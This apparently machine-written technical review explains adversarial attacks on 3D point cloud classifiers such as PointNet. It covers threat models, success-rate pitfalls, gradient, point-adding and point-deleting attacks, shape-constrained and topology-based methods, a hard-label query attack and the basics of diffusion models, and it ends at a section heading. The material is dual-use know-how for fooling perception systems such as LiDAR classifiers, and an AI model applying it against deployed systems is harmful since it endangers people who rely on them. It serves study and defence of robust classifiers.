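# Adversarial attacks on 3D point cloud classifiers, and how diffusion models generate them

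## Point clouds, the networks that classify them, and the rules of an attack

An adversarial attack on a 3D point cloud classifier deliberately changes the input so that the classifier mislabels an object that a person would still name correctly. A point cloud is an unordered set of 3D coordinates sampled from the surface of an object or scene. Laser scanners on cars and robots produce point clouds, and a neural network then assigns one label, such as "chair" or "airplane", to a set of about a thousand points.

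Research on attacking point cloud classifiers grew out of image recognition. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues found that deep image classifiers fail on inputs modified to mislead them (Naderi and Bajić, 2023, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on 3D Point Cloud Classification*). Networks for 3D data turned out to have the same weakness. Many attacks on those networks move, add or delete points in an existing cloud. A newer family uses diffusion models, generative networks that turn random points into a shape over many small steps, so the attacker can make a misleading object from scratch or from a fragment. In *Transferable 3D Adversarial Shape Completion using Diffusion Models*, Dai and Xiao (2024) describe their method as pioneering work of this kind.

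### Where the points come from

Outdoor point clouds usually come from LiDAR, which times the return of laser pulses. For indoor use, *PointConv* (Wu, Qi and Li, 2018) lists laser scanners, time-of-flight cameras such as the Kinect, and structured-light sensors such as those on the iPhone X. *Dynamic Graph CNN for Learning on Point Clouds* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2018) adds stereo reconstruction, which recovers depth from overlapping photographs. These instruments record only the surfaces in their line of sight, so a scan of a parked car from the pavement misses the far side.

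Researchers who want clean data start instead from computer-aided design (CAD) models, which describe an object as a mesh of flat faces. In *PointNet*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2016) sampled 1,024 points uniformly over those faces, in proportion to their area, and scaled the cloud to fit a sphere of radius 1. Clouds made this way cover the whole mesh evenly, including parts such as the underside of a chair's seat, and contain no sensor noise.

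A file has to list the points in some order, but the order is arbitrary. A cloud of N points can be listed in N! different orders (for 1,024 points, a number with more than 2,600 digits). All of them describe the same object, so a classifier's output should not depend on which one the file uses.

Point density is also arbitrary, because it depends on how the object was scanned. Qi, Yi and colleagues (2017), in *PointNet++*, attribute its variation to perspective, distance from the scanner and motion. Wu and colleagues add that many sensors have difficulty near the boundaries of planes. A dense patch on a car door therefore reflects where the scanner stood and gives no information about what a car is. Networks do not automatically ignore density. When Qi, Yi and colleagues deleted points at test time, a version of their network with a single neighbourhood scale, trained only on uniformly dense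 clouds, failed to generalise to sparse ones. A version with several neighbourhood scales, trained on randomly thinned clouds, lost less than 1% of accuracy as the count fell from 1,024 points to 256.

### PointNet and its critical points

Earlier networks mostly avoided the ordering problem by converting the cloud into a 3D grid of cells or a set of rendered pictures. PointNet was the first well-known design to take the raw coordinates, and it is still the classifier on which many attacks begin. Its core is a single formula:

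$$f(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\gamma\Big(\max_{i}\,h(x_i)\Big)$$

Here $h$ is a small neural network that takes the three coordinates of one point and returns a list of K numbers. It processes each point separately, with the same weights. The maximum then keeps the largest value in each position across all the points' lists, which leaves one list of K numbers for the whole cloud. A last network $\gamma$ turns this list into a score for each class. Because the maximum does not depend on the order of the points, neither do the scores.

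Qi and colleagues compared taking the maximum over points with alternatives on the same 40-class problem. An ordinary network reached 24.2% accuracy with unsorted coordinates and 45.0% with sorted ones. A recurrent network, which reads the points as a sequence, reached 78.5%. Averaging over points gave 83.8%, and taking the maximum gave 87.1%. Adding two small alignment networks, which rotate and stretch the input and the intermediate features into a standard pose, raised this to 89.2%.

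In each of the K channels, a single point normally supplies the maximum and the other points have no influence on that channel, which matters a great deal to an attacker. The points that supply the maxima are called critical points. "PointNet: Deep Learning on Point Sets for 3D Classification and Segmentation" proves that there are at most K of them, and that the output stays exactly the same when points are removed or added, as long as all the critical points remain and no new point exceeds the existing maximum in any channel.

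The bound alone is weaker than it looks, because K was 1,024 in the network used for the ordering test, the same as the number of input points, so the theorem would permit every point to be critical. The stronger evidence comes from experiments. With half the points missing, accuracy fell by only 2.4 to 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the missing points were chosen, whereas VoxNet, a grid-based classifier, dropped from 86.3% to 46.0% in a similar test. In pictures, the critical points look something like a skeleton of the object.

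So PointNet tolerates random damage well, because most of it hits points that do not determine the output. An attacker who can find the critical points can target them and ignore the rest of the cloud. The theorem also implies that an attack cannot succeed if it leaves the critical points alone and pushes no channel above its maximum.

### What later classifiers add

PointNet processes each point separately until it takes the maximum of each feature across all points, so it has no direct measure of local structure such as an edge or a curved rim. Most later designs add such a measure.

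PointNet++ applies PointNet to small overlapping neighbourhoods, then to groups of those neighbourhoods, to build a description of the whole cloud from its parts. DGCNN (Wang et al.) links each point to its nearest neighbours and computes a feature for every link. It redraws the links at each layer according to how similar the points' features are, instead of how close the points are in space. PointConv adapts the convolution used in image networks. A small network computes the filter weight for any offset between two points, and a correction for local density gives points in crowded areas less weight. *Walk in the Cloud* (Xiang, Zhang et al., 2021) introduced CurveNet, which connects points into curves by guided walks from neighbour to neighbour and adds the curves' features back to the points.

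Point transformers, such as the one in *Point Transformer* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), use self-attention, an operation in which the network weighs each point's features against those of other points. According to *Transfer Learning with Point Transformers* (2024), they use self-attention because it works on sets of any size, whatever the order of the points.

Mamba-type networks, unlike PointNet, depend on the order of the points. Mamba is a sequence model whose computation grows only linearly with the length of its input, which is attractive for large clouds, but the points must first be arranged in a sequence. *PointMamba* (2024) arranges a sample of key points along a space-filling curve, a path that winds through every cell of a grid. *Point Cloud Mamba* (2024) uses several orderings, each of which keeps neighbours in the sequence adjacent in space. *PointNet* had argued years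 earlier that, in general, no ordering stays stable when points move slightly. *CloudMamba* (2025) reports that results with space-filling curves depend heavily on the size of the grid cells, which is a sign of this difficulty. It is worth testing whether an attacker could exploit it in any such network by nudging points across cell boundaries.

Accuracy on unperturbed point clouds has improved modestly. On the 40-class benchmark, PointNet scored 89.2%, PointNet++ scored 90.7% from the same kind of input, and CurveNet scored 94.2%. Differences in architecture matter more for attacks than these gains in accuracy. For example, PointNet's critical-point theorem depends on $h$ processing each point independently. In DGCNN, moving a point also changes its neighbours' features, so the theorem's guarantee does not directly carry over.

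### The datasets

ModelNet40 is the standard benchmark and the source of the accuracies above. It contains 12,311 CAD models in 40 categories of man-made objects, with 9,843 for training and 2,468 for testing.

ShapeNet is a larger synthetic collection with several subsets. The subset for labelling the parts of objects has 16,881 shapes in 16 categories. Dai and Xiao used another subset, ShapeNetCore, for their attacks. It has 42,003 shapes in 55 categories, with 31,535 for training and 10,468 for testing. They chose it because they considered ModelNet40 insufficient for training a diffusion model, but the public diffusion models they used cover only three categories: airplanes, chairs and cars.

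Both collections are unbalanced. By Dai and Xiao's count, the five largest classes hold half of the ShapeNet data and 30% of ModelNet40.

ScanObjectNN consists of scans of real indoor objects, so its clouds have the gaps and noise that a sensor produces. Results on ModelNet40 or ShapeNet alone cover only complete, evenly sampled shapes, which no scanner would return. PointNet roughly estimated the difference by simulating Kinect scans of CAD models from random viewpoints. The network's score for labelling the parts of an object fell by 5.3 points, which is tolerable, but the test involved neither classification nor an attack.

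### What counts as an attack

Let $x$ be a cloud with true label $y$ and $f$ the classifier. The attacker looks for a second cloud $x_{adv}$ that solves

$$\min\; D(x,x_{adv})\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x_{adv})=y_{adv},\qquad y_{adv}\neq y$$

where $D$ is some measure of the distance between two clouds. In an untargeted attack any wrong label will do. In a targeted attack the attacker names the wrong label in advance, for instance "lamp" for a chair, which is harder because only one of the 39 wrong answers in ModelNet40 counts. In practice many attackers turn the problem round: they fix the largest distance they will accept and search within it for a cloud that the classifier gets wrong.

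The formula has no term for the class a person would assign to $x_{adv}$. If an attack turns a chair into a stool and the network labels it "stool", the result satisfies the constraint even though the network has made no mistake. A small value of $D$ serves as a proxy for label preservation, the requirement that a person would still give the adversarial shape its original class. This proxy is reasonable for slight perturbations but becomes less reliable as the permitted change grows, and a generated shape may have no original to be close to.

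The difficulty of an attack depends on what the attacker can obtain from the target model, the classifier the attack is meant to fool. Naderi and Bajić distinguish white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the architecture and all the parameters, from black-box attacks, in which the attacker has only inputs and outputs. Attacks with partial knowledge fall between the two. The term "black-box" covers at least three different situations, so it is too imprecise for judging a claim.

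| Access | What the attacker obtains from the target | How the attack proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | Parameters and gradients | Follow the gradient that raises the target's error |
| Black-box, score queries | A score for every class, for each cloud sent in | Try changes and keep those that lower the score of the true class |
| Black-box, hard-label queries | Only the winning class, for each cloud sent in | Search for the boundary where the label flips |
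| Black-box, transfer | Nothing before the attack | Make the shape on a surrogate model, then apply it to the target |

A surrogate model is a classifier that the attacker controls and whose gradients shape the adversarial cloud. Transfer is the strictest of these conditions, since the attacker gets no feedback, and the most relevant when the target is part of someone else's product. Published threat models can be hard to place in the table. *Generating Adversarial Point Clouds Using Diffusion Model* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports a black-box success rate of about 90%. The paper restricts the attacker's access to the target's parameters and outputs, but its method includes a module that sends queries, and the shapes are also meant to deceive classifiers the attacker has never accessed. Readers have to establish which condition each success rate was measured under before comparing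 it with results from other papers.

### Success rate and budget

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of adversarial shapes that the target misclassifies. Most problems with this metric come from the choice of which shapes to include in the denominator. PointNet mislabels 10.8% of the ModelNet40 test shapes without any attack, so unless evaluators exclude those shapes, an attack that does nothing would have an untargeted ASR of 10.8%.

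Filtering an attack's outputs can also inflate the ASR. Dai and Xiao generate 20 views for each partial shape and keep only those that fool the surrogate models, so the ASR on other classifiers covers only the shapes that passed this filter. An attacker can legitimately discard failures, but the resulting ASR is not the chance that an arbitrary generated shape succeeds.

Rare classes, on which the classifier had little training, can account for most of an attack's average success rate over all classes. In a transfer test on ShapeNet, Dai and Xiao found that the five largest classes made up half of the data but only 14% of the successful adversarial shapes.

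The perturbation budget, epsilon (ε), is the most that an attack may change any coordinate, so it bounds the ℓ∞ norm of the difference between the original and altered clouds. The usual alternatives are the ℓ2 norm, which adds up movement over the whole cloud, and the ℓ0 norm, which counts how many points changed. All three need clouds with equal numbers of points.

An epsilon can only be judged against the scale of the coordinates. Dai and Xiao compare attacks at ε = 0.16. If the clouds follow the PointNet convention and fit in a sphere of radius 1, an object is at most 2 units across, and each point may move by up to 8% of that width along each axis. A point that moves the full amount on all three axes travels 0.16 × √3, or about 0.28 units. For a chair one metre across, that is 8 centimetres along each axis and nearly 14 centimetres in total.

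This limit is large. Many chair legs are thinner than 8 centimetres, so an attack can move a point from the middle of a leg well into the empty air around it. By comparison, PointNet jittered its training clouds with random noise of standard deviation 0.02, one eighth of this epsilon. If the shapes are scaled to fit a cube with sides of length 1 instead of the sphere, the same 0.16 allows a relative movement about twice as large, so two papers with equal epsilons may allow quite different attacks.

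The same limit can also mean something different in a diffusion attack. Dai and Xiao apply the 0.16 limit to the adversarial adjustment within individual denoising steps, not to the distance between a finished shape and an original. They acknowledge that their sampling can produce clouds with completely different shapes.

### Diffusion models on point clouds

A diffusion model consists of a fixed procedure that destroys shapes and a trained network that reverses it. The forward process takes a real cloud $x_0$ and adds random noise in T steps (Dai and Xiao use 1,000):

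$$q(x_t\mid x_{t-1})=\mathcal{N}\big(x_t;\ \sqrt{1-\beta_t}\,x_{t-1},\ \beta_t I\big)$$

Each step multiplies every coordinate by $\sqrt{1-\beta_t}$, which shrinks it slightly, then adds Gaussian noise of variance $\beta_t$, a small number between 0 and 1 that the designer sets for each step. The shrinking keeps the cloud from spreading out as noise is added. If the coordinates had variance 1 before the step, they have variance $(1-\beta_t)+\beta_t=1$ after it.

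Because a sum of Gaussian noises is again Gaussian, the T steps collapse into one. With $\alpha_t=1-\beta_t$ and $\bar\alpha_t$ for the product of all the $\alpha$ up to step t,

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\eta$$

where $\eta$ is standard Gaussian noise. As t grows, $\bar\alpha_t$ approaches zero and the original shape fades out, until only a round fuzz of random points remains.

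The reverse process runs the other way, and it needs learning, since many different shapes could lie behind the same fuzz. Each of its steps is also a Gaussian:

$$p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)=\mathcal{N}\big(x_{t-1};\ \mu_\theta(x_t,t),\ \beta_t I\big)$$

The mean $\mu_\theta$ comes from a neural network. In training, the network receives clouds to which the forward process has added a known amount of noise, and it learns to estimate that noise. To generate a shape, the user draws random points $x_T$ and repeats the following update from t = T down to 1, where $\hat\eta_\theta$ is the network's noise estimate and $\eta$ is fresh noise:

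$$x_{t-1}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(x_t-\frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\hat\eta_\theta(x_t,t)\right)+\sqrt{\beta_t}\,\eta$$

Each pass subtracts a small part of the estimated noise and adds fresh noise. In a single step, the fresh noise is usually larger than the amount subtracted, but its direction is random each time, while the subtractions consistently move the points towards a plausible shape and their effect accumulates. The points look disorganised for most of the run, and a recognisable object emerges late. The many small steps are useful to an attacker, who can shift the points towards misclassification at some steps (adversarial guidance) and use the remaining steps to clean up the shape.

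On its own, the process generates a plausible chair but not a particular one, so the attack formula above has no $x$ from which to measure a distance.

Shape completion pins part of the object down. The user supplies a partial shape $s$ (Dai and Xiao write $z_0$ for it), the model leaves those points where they are, and the reverse step denoises only the remaining points $\tilde{x}$:

$$p_\theta(\tilde x_{t-1}\mid\tilde x_t,s)=\mathcal{N}\big(\tilde x_{t-1};\ \mu_\theta(x_t,s,t),\ \beta_t I\big)$$

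Dai and Xiao's attack fixes 200 of the cloud's 2,048 points, a fragment taken from a real object. More than nine tenths of the cloud is new, so the fragment ties the result only loosely to that object, and a person still has to confirm that the finished shape belongs to the fragment's class.

A diffusion model can be conditioned on a latent code $z$, a short vector that summarises a shape, without fixing any points. An encoder network computes $z$ from an existing cloud, and every reverse step takes it as an extra input, so the mean becomes $\mu_\theta(x_t,t,z)$. In the version that Zhao and colleagues use, the model treats each point as an independent draw from the distribution of points on the shape and denoises it separately. The legs of a generated chair therefore meet its seat only if $z$ contains the information needed to place them. With a different $z$, the same random points move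 towards a different object. Zhao and colleagues use this property in their attack by taking the code from a shape of another class.

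## Attacks that move, add or remove points

Attackers were editing the points of existing clouds several years before Dai and Xiao used a diffusion model to generate adversarial ones. Most of the methods below date from 2018 to 2024, but newer papers still use them as baselines, and diffusion attacks reuse their central step of following the classifier's gradient. The only recent attack covered is Topo-ADV, from 2026.

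### Following the gradient

An attacker with white-box access can compute how a slight change in any coordinate affects the classifier's loss J, which is small when the network gives the true class a high score. The gradient of J with respect to the coordinates has three numbers per point, or 3,072 for a cloud of 1,024 points. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower J, while the attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the points to raise it.

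The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), first devised for images, does this in one step: it shifts every coordinate by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. According to Naderi and Bajić, two groups extended it to 3D data in 2019. One large step is crude, because the gradient describes the loss only close to the current cloud. Iterative FGSM (I-FGSM) takes many small steps of size $a$ instead:

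$$x^{(t+1)}=\mathrm{clip}_{x,\epsilon}\Big[x^{(t)}+a\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla J(f(x^{(t)}),y)\big)\Big]$$

Each round computes the gradient at the current cloud, moves every coordinate by $a$ in the direction that raises the loss, and clips any coordinate that is now more than ε from its original value. Projected gradient descent (PGD) generalizes this procedure by projecting the cloud back into a permitted region after each step. Clipping each coordinate makes the region around each point a box, but other limits give other shapes. For example, the region is a ball if the limit applies to the straight-line distance each point moves.

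A toy classifier shows how this works on a network that takes a maximum, as PointNet does. Its input is three points on a line, at x = 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0. The score is the largest x-coordinate minus 0.9, and the classifier outputs "A" if the score is positive and "B" if negative. Only the largest coordinate affects the score, so the gradient is 1 for the third point and 0 for the other two. The attacker lowers the score in steps of 0.04, with ε = 0.16.

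| Step | Third point | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.10 | A |
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.06 | A |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.02 | A |
| 3 | 0.88 | −0.02 | B |
| 4 | 0.84 | −0.06 | B |

The label flips at the third step, and the fourth moves the point to 0.84, the limit set by ε. A fifth step would move it to 0.80, but clipping would return it to 0.84. The other two points never move because their gradient is always zero. In PointNet, the gradient likewise reaches only points that supply a maximum somewhere in the network, but there are far more such points than in the toy example.

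### Trading success against distance

The toy attack kept going after the label had flipped, so it moved the point further than necessary. An older attack on images, by Carlini and Wagner, looks for the smallest change that works. Xiang, Qi and Li (2018), in *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds*, adapted it to point clouds. (This Xiang is not the one behind CurveNet, but Qi is the first author of PointNet.) Their attack minimises

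$$g(x')+\lambda\,D(x,x'),\qquad g(x')=\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t}Z_i(x')-Z_t(x'),\;0\Big)$$

where $Z_i$ is the network's raw score for class i and t is the wrong class the attacker has chosen. The term g measures how far the target class trails the leading class, and it is zero once the target class wins. D is the distance from the original cloud, and λ sets the price of distance.

The toy example shows why λ must be chosen carefully. Let g be the score while it is positive, and let D be the distance the third point has moved. Each unit of movement lowers g by 1 and raises the distance term by λ. If λ is greater than 1, any movement increases g + λD, so the point stays at 1.0 and the attack fails. If λ is less than 1, the point moves only as far as the boundary at 0.9, travelling 0.10 instead of 0.16. (Later versions replace the zero in g with a small negative number, −κ, so that the cloud ends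 up slightly beyond the boundary.) In real networks, the threshold for λ varies between clouds, so Xiang and colleagues ran a ten-step binary search over λ and kept the successful cloud with the smallest distance.

They took 25 test shapes from each of ten ModelNet40 classes and aimed each shape at the nine other classes. All 2,250 of these attacks on PointNet succeeded. With objects scaled to fit a ball of radius 1, the ℓ2 distance averaged 0.30 over all pairs of classes and 0.47 for the hardest pair.

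### Adding points

An attacker can also add new points around the object without moving the existing ones. A new point could go anywhere in space, so Xiang and colleagues narrow the search by placing copies of critical points exactly on top of the originals, which the optimiser then moves. Duplicates do not change the result of PointNet's max pooling, so the attack starts from the model's original output. Copies that barely move do not change the object's shape, and the attacker can discard them.

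Since the two clouds now have different numbers of points, D has to be the Hausdorff or the Chamfer distance. Both gave 100% targeted success. The attack added 88 points on average under the Hausdorff distance and 51 under the Chamfer distance, but the Chamfer version left more obvious outliers. The Chamfer distance is an average, so a few distant points raise it only slightly as long as the others stay close.

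The same team tried a harder task in which all the new points had to form compact clusters. Attacks with one cluster succeeded 78.8% of the time, compared with 98.2% for two and 99.3% for three. A single cluster had to be large, averaging 0.54 across, more than a quarter of the ball's diameter. With three clusters, the average fell to 0.18. Attacks that placed miniature airplanes near the object succeeded 54.6% of the time with one airplane and 97.3% with three.

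In PointNet, adding a point can only raise the maximum in a channel, and removing a point can only lower it. Moving a point can raise some maxima and lower others. Adding points could never flip the toy from A to B, but it can still fool the real network, because high values in some channels may count against the true class in the last stage.

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2019) reach a similar ranking by a more general argument in *Geometry-Aware Generation of Adversarial Point Clouds*. They say that an attack's strength depends on how many points the optimiser can adjust, so moving points is arguably the most effective approach and removing them the least.

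An attack can also succeed by altering only a few points. *Minimal Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning on 3D Point Clouds* (2020) covers moving and adding points in one formulation that keeps the number of altered points small. In its first example, moving 15 of 1,024 points fools PointNet. Naderi and Bajić describe attacks that sometimes need only one point, although it may have to be far from the surface.

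### Removing the most salient points

Deleting a point is a discrete change, so an attacker cannot compute a gradient for it, and trying every subset of points would take far too long. *PointCloud Saliency Maps* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2018) approximates deletion by moving a point towards the centre of the cloud, where it carries little information about the object's shape. The approximation was tested on thousands of pairs of clouds, with 100 points deleted from one cloud and the same 100 moved to the centre in the other. PointNet gave both clouds the same label more than 95% of the time.

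The saliency of point i is then

$$s_i=-\frac{\partial J}{\partial r_i}\,r_i^{\,1+\alpha}$$

where $r_i$ is the point's distance from the centre, which Zheng and colleagues define as the median of each coordinate, and α is a scaling constant that they set to 1. A high score means that the loss rises quickly as the point moves inwards. In the toy, the centre is at 0.5, so the outermost point has r = 0.5. If J is the negative of the score, that point's saliency is 0.5² = 0.25, and the other two points have saliency 0. Deleting the outermost point leaves 0.5 as the largest coordinate and takes the score from 0.1 to −0.4 at once.

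The attack deletes the five points with the highest scores, recomputes the map for the points that remain, and repeats. On ModelNet40, removing 200 of 1,024 points in this way cut PointNet's accuracy to 44.3%. Removing 200 points at random left it at 87.7%, and the best strategy based on PointNet's critical points reduced it to 58.1%. The critical-point theorem identifies points that matter but, unlike the saliency score, does not rank them.

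These numbers probably overstate how often the network was fooled. Zheng and colleagues observe that the deleted points cluster in parts that people also rely on to recognise the object. Their opening figure shows clouds in which removing 5% of the points can mislead a human viewer. When it does, the altered cloud fails the requirement to preserve the label. Xiang and colleagues barred their attacker from removing points to guarantee that the cloud still covered the object's surface.

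### Why moved points become outliers

At the end of the toy attack, one point has moved 0.16 and its neighbours have not moved. Wen and colleagues found the same pattern on real classifiers, where an optimiser without proper constraints tends to move a small share of the points a long way instead of shifting all of them slightly.

The usual distance limits do little to prevent this. An ℓ2 distance of 0.30 over 1,024 points could mean that every point moved by about 0.009, which would be hard to see, or that a single point moved by 0.30. Neither the norm nor the clip depends on where a point's neighbours are or which way the surface runs, and the gradient often points straight off the surface.

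People notice the result more easily than they notice noise in a photograph. According to Wen and colleagues, weak noise in a photograph is hard to see among the textures and patterns already there. A point cloud has no texture or shading, so people judge its shape mostly from depth and outline, and a stray point spoils the outline. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) similarly write in *PWAVEP* that the early attacks borrowed from images had high success rates but left conspicuous outliers detached from the surface.

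### Attacks that constrain the shape

The KNN attack, by Tsai and colleagues (2020), was an early response. It keeps the Carlini-Wagner form, uses the Chamfer distance for D, and adds a penalty on the average distance between each point and its k nearest neighbours. The penalty rises when a point moves away from its neighbours, which keeps the cloud compact, but Wen and colleagues describe the resulting surfaces as rugged.

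GeoA3, the attack Wen and colleagues propose, also compares curvature. Its full loss is

$$L_{\text{GeoA3}}=-\log\frac{e^{Z_t(x')}}{\sum_i e^{Z_i(x')}}+\beta\,\big(D_C+\lambda_1 D_H+\lambda_2 D_K\big)$$

The first term falls as the network becomes more confident in the target class t but never reaches zero, so the optimiser keeps trying to raise that confidence after the label has flipped. $D_C$ is the Chamfer distance, $D_H$ is the Hausdorff distance measured from the new cloud to the old one, and $D_K$ is the curvature term. The default weights are λ₁ = 0.1 and λ₂ = 1, and a binary search sets β for each attack.

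The curvature term starts from a simple measurement at each point p:

$$\kappa(p)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{q\in N(p)}\left|\left\langle\frac{q-p}{\lVert q-p\rVert},\,n_p\right\rangle\right|$$

Here N(p) is the set of the k = 16 nearest neighbours of p, and $n_p$ is the normal, the direction perpendicular to the surface. On a flat tabletop, the direction from p to every neighbour is at right angles to the normal, so κ is 0. At the tip of a thin spike, the neighbours lie almost along the normal, and κ approaches 1. $D_K$ is the average squared difference between κ at each new point and κ at the nearest original point, so it increases when a flat area becomes bumpy but not when a sharp corner stays sharp.

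The Hausdorff distance penalizes a single stray point much more than the Chamfer distance does. In a cloud of 1,024 points, one point that strays 0.16 from the surface adds about 0.000025 to the Chamfer distance, which squares the displacement and averages over all the points. The Hausdorff distance takes the largest squared displacement, which is 0.0256. Even after it is multiplied by its weight of 0.1, this penalty is about a hundred times larger than the point's contribution to the Chamfer distance.

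SI-Adv, the attack in *Shape-invariant 3D Adversarial Point Clouds* (2022), moves points only along the tangent plane, the flat sheet that just touches the surface at each point. For each point, it switches to coordinates in which this plane is horizontal and discards the vertical part of the loss gradient. If the two horizontal parts are $g_1$ and $g_2$, the loss changes at a rate of $g_1\cos\theta+g_2\sin\theta$ as the point slides in direction θ. The attack uses the largest possible rate, $\sqrt{g_1^2+g_2^2}$, as the point's sensitivity. It moves the most sensitive points and then converts the cloud back to ordinary coordinates.

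A tangent plane matches a curved surface only near the point of contact, so the steps must be small. On a chair leg of radius 0.05, a point that moves 0.05 along its tangent plane, at right angles to the leg's length, ends up 0.02 outside the surface. It is also uncertain how much the change of coordinates helps SI-Adv. *Eidos* (2024) tried the same transformation in its own attack, over 100 iterations under an ℓ2 constraint, and found that it helped little. Eidos already includes shape penalties, which may leave the transformation little to improve.

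If sliding points along a surface only produces an unusual sampling of it, sampling the surface again undoes the attack. Wen and colleagues had raised this further weakness in general terms before SI-Adv appeared. A variant of GeoA3 therefore moves points along the normal to deform the surface itself. When Wen and colleagues rebuilt a mesh from each altered cloud and sampled new points from it, 19.65% of this variant's attacks on PointNet still worked, compared with 14.78% for the KNN attack.

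Li and colleagues describe HiT-ADV as an attack that deforms the shape in regions where the surface is complex and the curvature changes sharply. A dent in a smooth tabletop would be obvious, but the same dent among the leaves of a potted plant would probably go unnoticed.

### Topo-ADV and changes of topology

Nampoothiry, Venkatapuram and colleagues (2026) base *Topo-ADV* on the hypothesis that classifiers depend on an object's topology, meaning its separate pieces, loops and enclosed cavities. They measure topology with persistent homology, which grows a ball around every point and records the ball size at which each feature appears and disappears. As the balls grow, separate pieces join, rings of points close into loops, and shells close around cavities. Later the loops and cavities fill in. The difference between the sizes at which a feature appears and disappears is its lifetime. The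 handle of a mug produces a loop with a long lifetime, while chance gaps between neighbouring points produce short-lived ones.

The attack minimises

$$L=\lambda_1 L_{\text{cls}}+\lambda_2\big(\alpha L_{\text{div}}+\beta L_{\text{dir}}\big)+\lambda_3 L_{\text{geom}}$$

with λ₁ = 10, λ₂ = 0.001, λ₃ = 5 and α = β = 1.

- $L_{\text{cls}}$ is an untargeted Carlini-Wagner term, the lead of the true class over its strongest rival, with a margin κ of 0.05.
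- $L_{\text{div}}$ is the squared difference between numerical summaries of the two clouds' topology.
- $L_{\text{dir}}$ adds up the lifetimes of the most persistent features. The attack first shortens these lifetimes and later switches the sign to lengthen them.
- $L_{\text{geom}}$ is the sum of the Chamfer distance and three penalties, on changes in the normals, on changes in curvature, and on points that move differently from their neighbours.

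The attack runs PGD for up to 300 steps. After each step it removes the part of the movement along the normal, as SI-Adv does, and then limits each point's total displacement to 0.55. If the objects fit a ball of radius 1, that limit is more than a quarter of the ball's diameter. It hardly constrains the attack, since raising it to 1.0 increased the success rate on PointNet only from 99.86% to 99.95%.

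The attack works, but there is only weak evidence that topology is the reason. With the misclassification term alone, success on PointNet was 99.19%. Adding the topology terms gave 99.09%, and the full loss gave 99.86%. The formula as printed also seems to conflict with the stated aim of driving the two topological summaries apart, since minimising $L_{\text{div}}$ would pull them together.

Nampoothiry and colleagues find that the topology changes, mostly in the cavities. Their test compares the entropy of the lifetimes, a measure of how evenly the lifetimes are spread. It counts any difference in entropy as a change of topology, so moving a few points in almost any way would count as a change.

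### White-box success rates

The paper also compares Topo-ADV with ten earlier attacks. The table gives the ModelNet40 success rates for the methods described above.

| Attack | ASR on PointNet | ASR on DGCNN |
|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM (ℓ∞) | 99.01% | 98.96% |
| Xiang and colleagues, moved points | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| KNN | 99.68% | 96.15% |
| GeoA3 | 100.00% | 99.71% |
| SI-Adv | 99.32% | 96.08% |
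| HiT-ADV | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| Topo-ADV | 99.86% | 100.00% |

Topo-ADV also reached 100% on both classifiers with ScanObjectNN, whose clouds come from real scans.

On PointNet, the success rates of all seven attacks are within one percentage point of each other. If the comparison used the whole ModelNet40 test set, KNN fell short of a perfect score by about eight shapes. High scores are unsurprising because a white-box attacker has exact gradients, thousands of coordinates to adjust and hundreds of steps to adjust them. A Carlini-Wagner attack also has no fixed limit on distance, so it can usually succeed by moving the points further. Good attacks therefore differ from poor ones in the size and shape of the changes they make.

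Wen and colleagues tested four targeted attacks that all had a 100% success rate on PointNet. After a simple filter removed 1% of the points as outliers, the success rate fell to 0.63% for an iterative gradient attack, 1.42% for the attack of Xiang and colleagues, 23.84% for KNN and 83.47% for GeoA3. A white-box success rate near 100% therefore shows that the classifier is vulnerable, but it is very weak evidence of which attack is better.

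### Attacks that rely on queries

SI-Adv also has a black-box version, which queries the target for its class scores. *3DHacker*, by Tao, Liu and colleagues, works under the stricter hard-label condition, where the target returns only the predicted class. It first blends the source cloud with clouds of other classes. It does this with a graph Fourier transform, because the order of the points is arbitrary and averaging their coordinates directly would distort both objects. The transform links each point to its neighbours and separates the broad shape (low frequencies) from fine detail (high frequencies). The blend takes 85% of its low frequencies but only 20% of its high frequencies from the source cloud.

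Among the blends that the target mislabels, the attack picks the one closest to the source. A binary search then moves this blend back towards the source until it lies on the decision boundary, where the label is about to flip. From there the attack repeats two steps:

1. It tries B random nudges $v_i$ and asks the target for a label each time. Nudges that give a wrong label count as +1, nudges that restore the true label count as −1, and the weighted average $\frac{1}{B}\sum_i \pm v_i$ estimates the direction that leads away from the true class.
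2. It moves the cloud a short way in that direction, then uses another binary search to pull the cloud back towards the source until it meets the boundary again, ideally at a closer point.

When moving the points no longer makes progress, the attack changes the point cloud's frequency components instead. This alters the whole shape at once and can help the attack escape a local optimum.

Tao and colleagues compared the attacks by distance, with each at 100% success. On PointNet, the Hausdorff distance was 0.0136 for 3DHacker, 0.0175 for GeoA3, 0.0204 for white-box SI-Adv and 0.0431 for score-based SI-Adv. 3DHacker has a larger ℓ2 distance (0.86) than the white-box attacks GeoA3 (0.66) and SI-Adv (0.76) because it moves every point a little. Xiang and colleagues' 2018 white-box attack beats 3DHacker on PointNet by both measures, with a Hausdorff distance of 0.0105 and an ℓ2 distance of 0.55.

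The hard-label attack also needs many queries. With B = 50 and 200 rounds, estimating directions takes 10,000 queries per cloud, not counting those for the blends, binary searches or frequency adjustments. Cutting B to 10 reduces the 10,000 queries to 2,000 but raises the ℓ2 distance on PointNet from 0.86 to 1.37. Keeping B at 50 and halving the rounds to 100 takes 5,000 queries and gives a distance of 1.16. An attacker limited to a few hundred queries would have to accept a much larger change to the cloud or use a different method.

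## Guiding a diffusion model with a classifier's gradients

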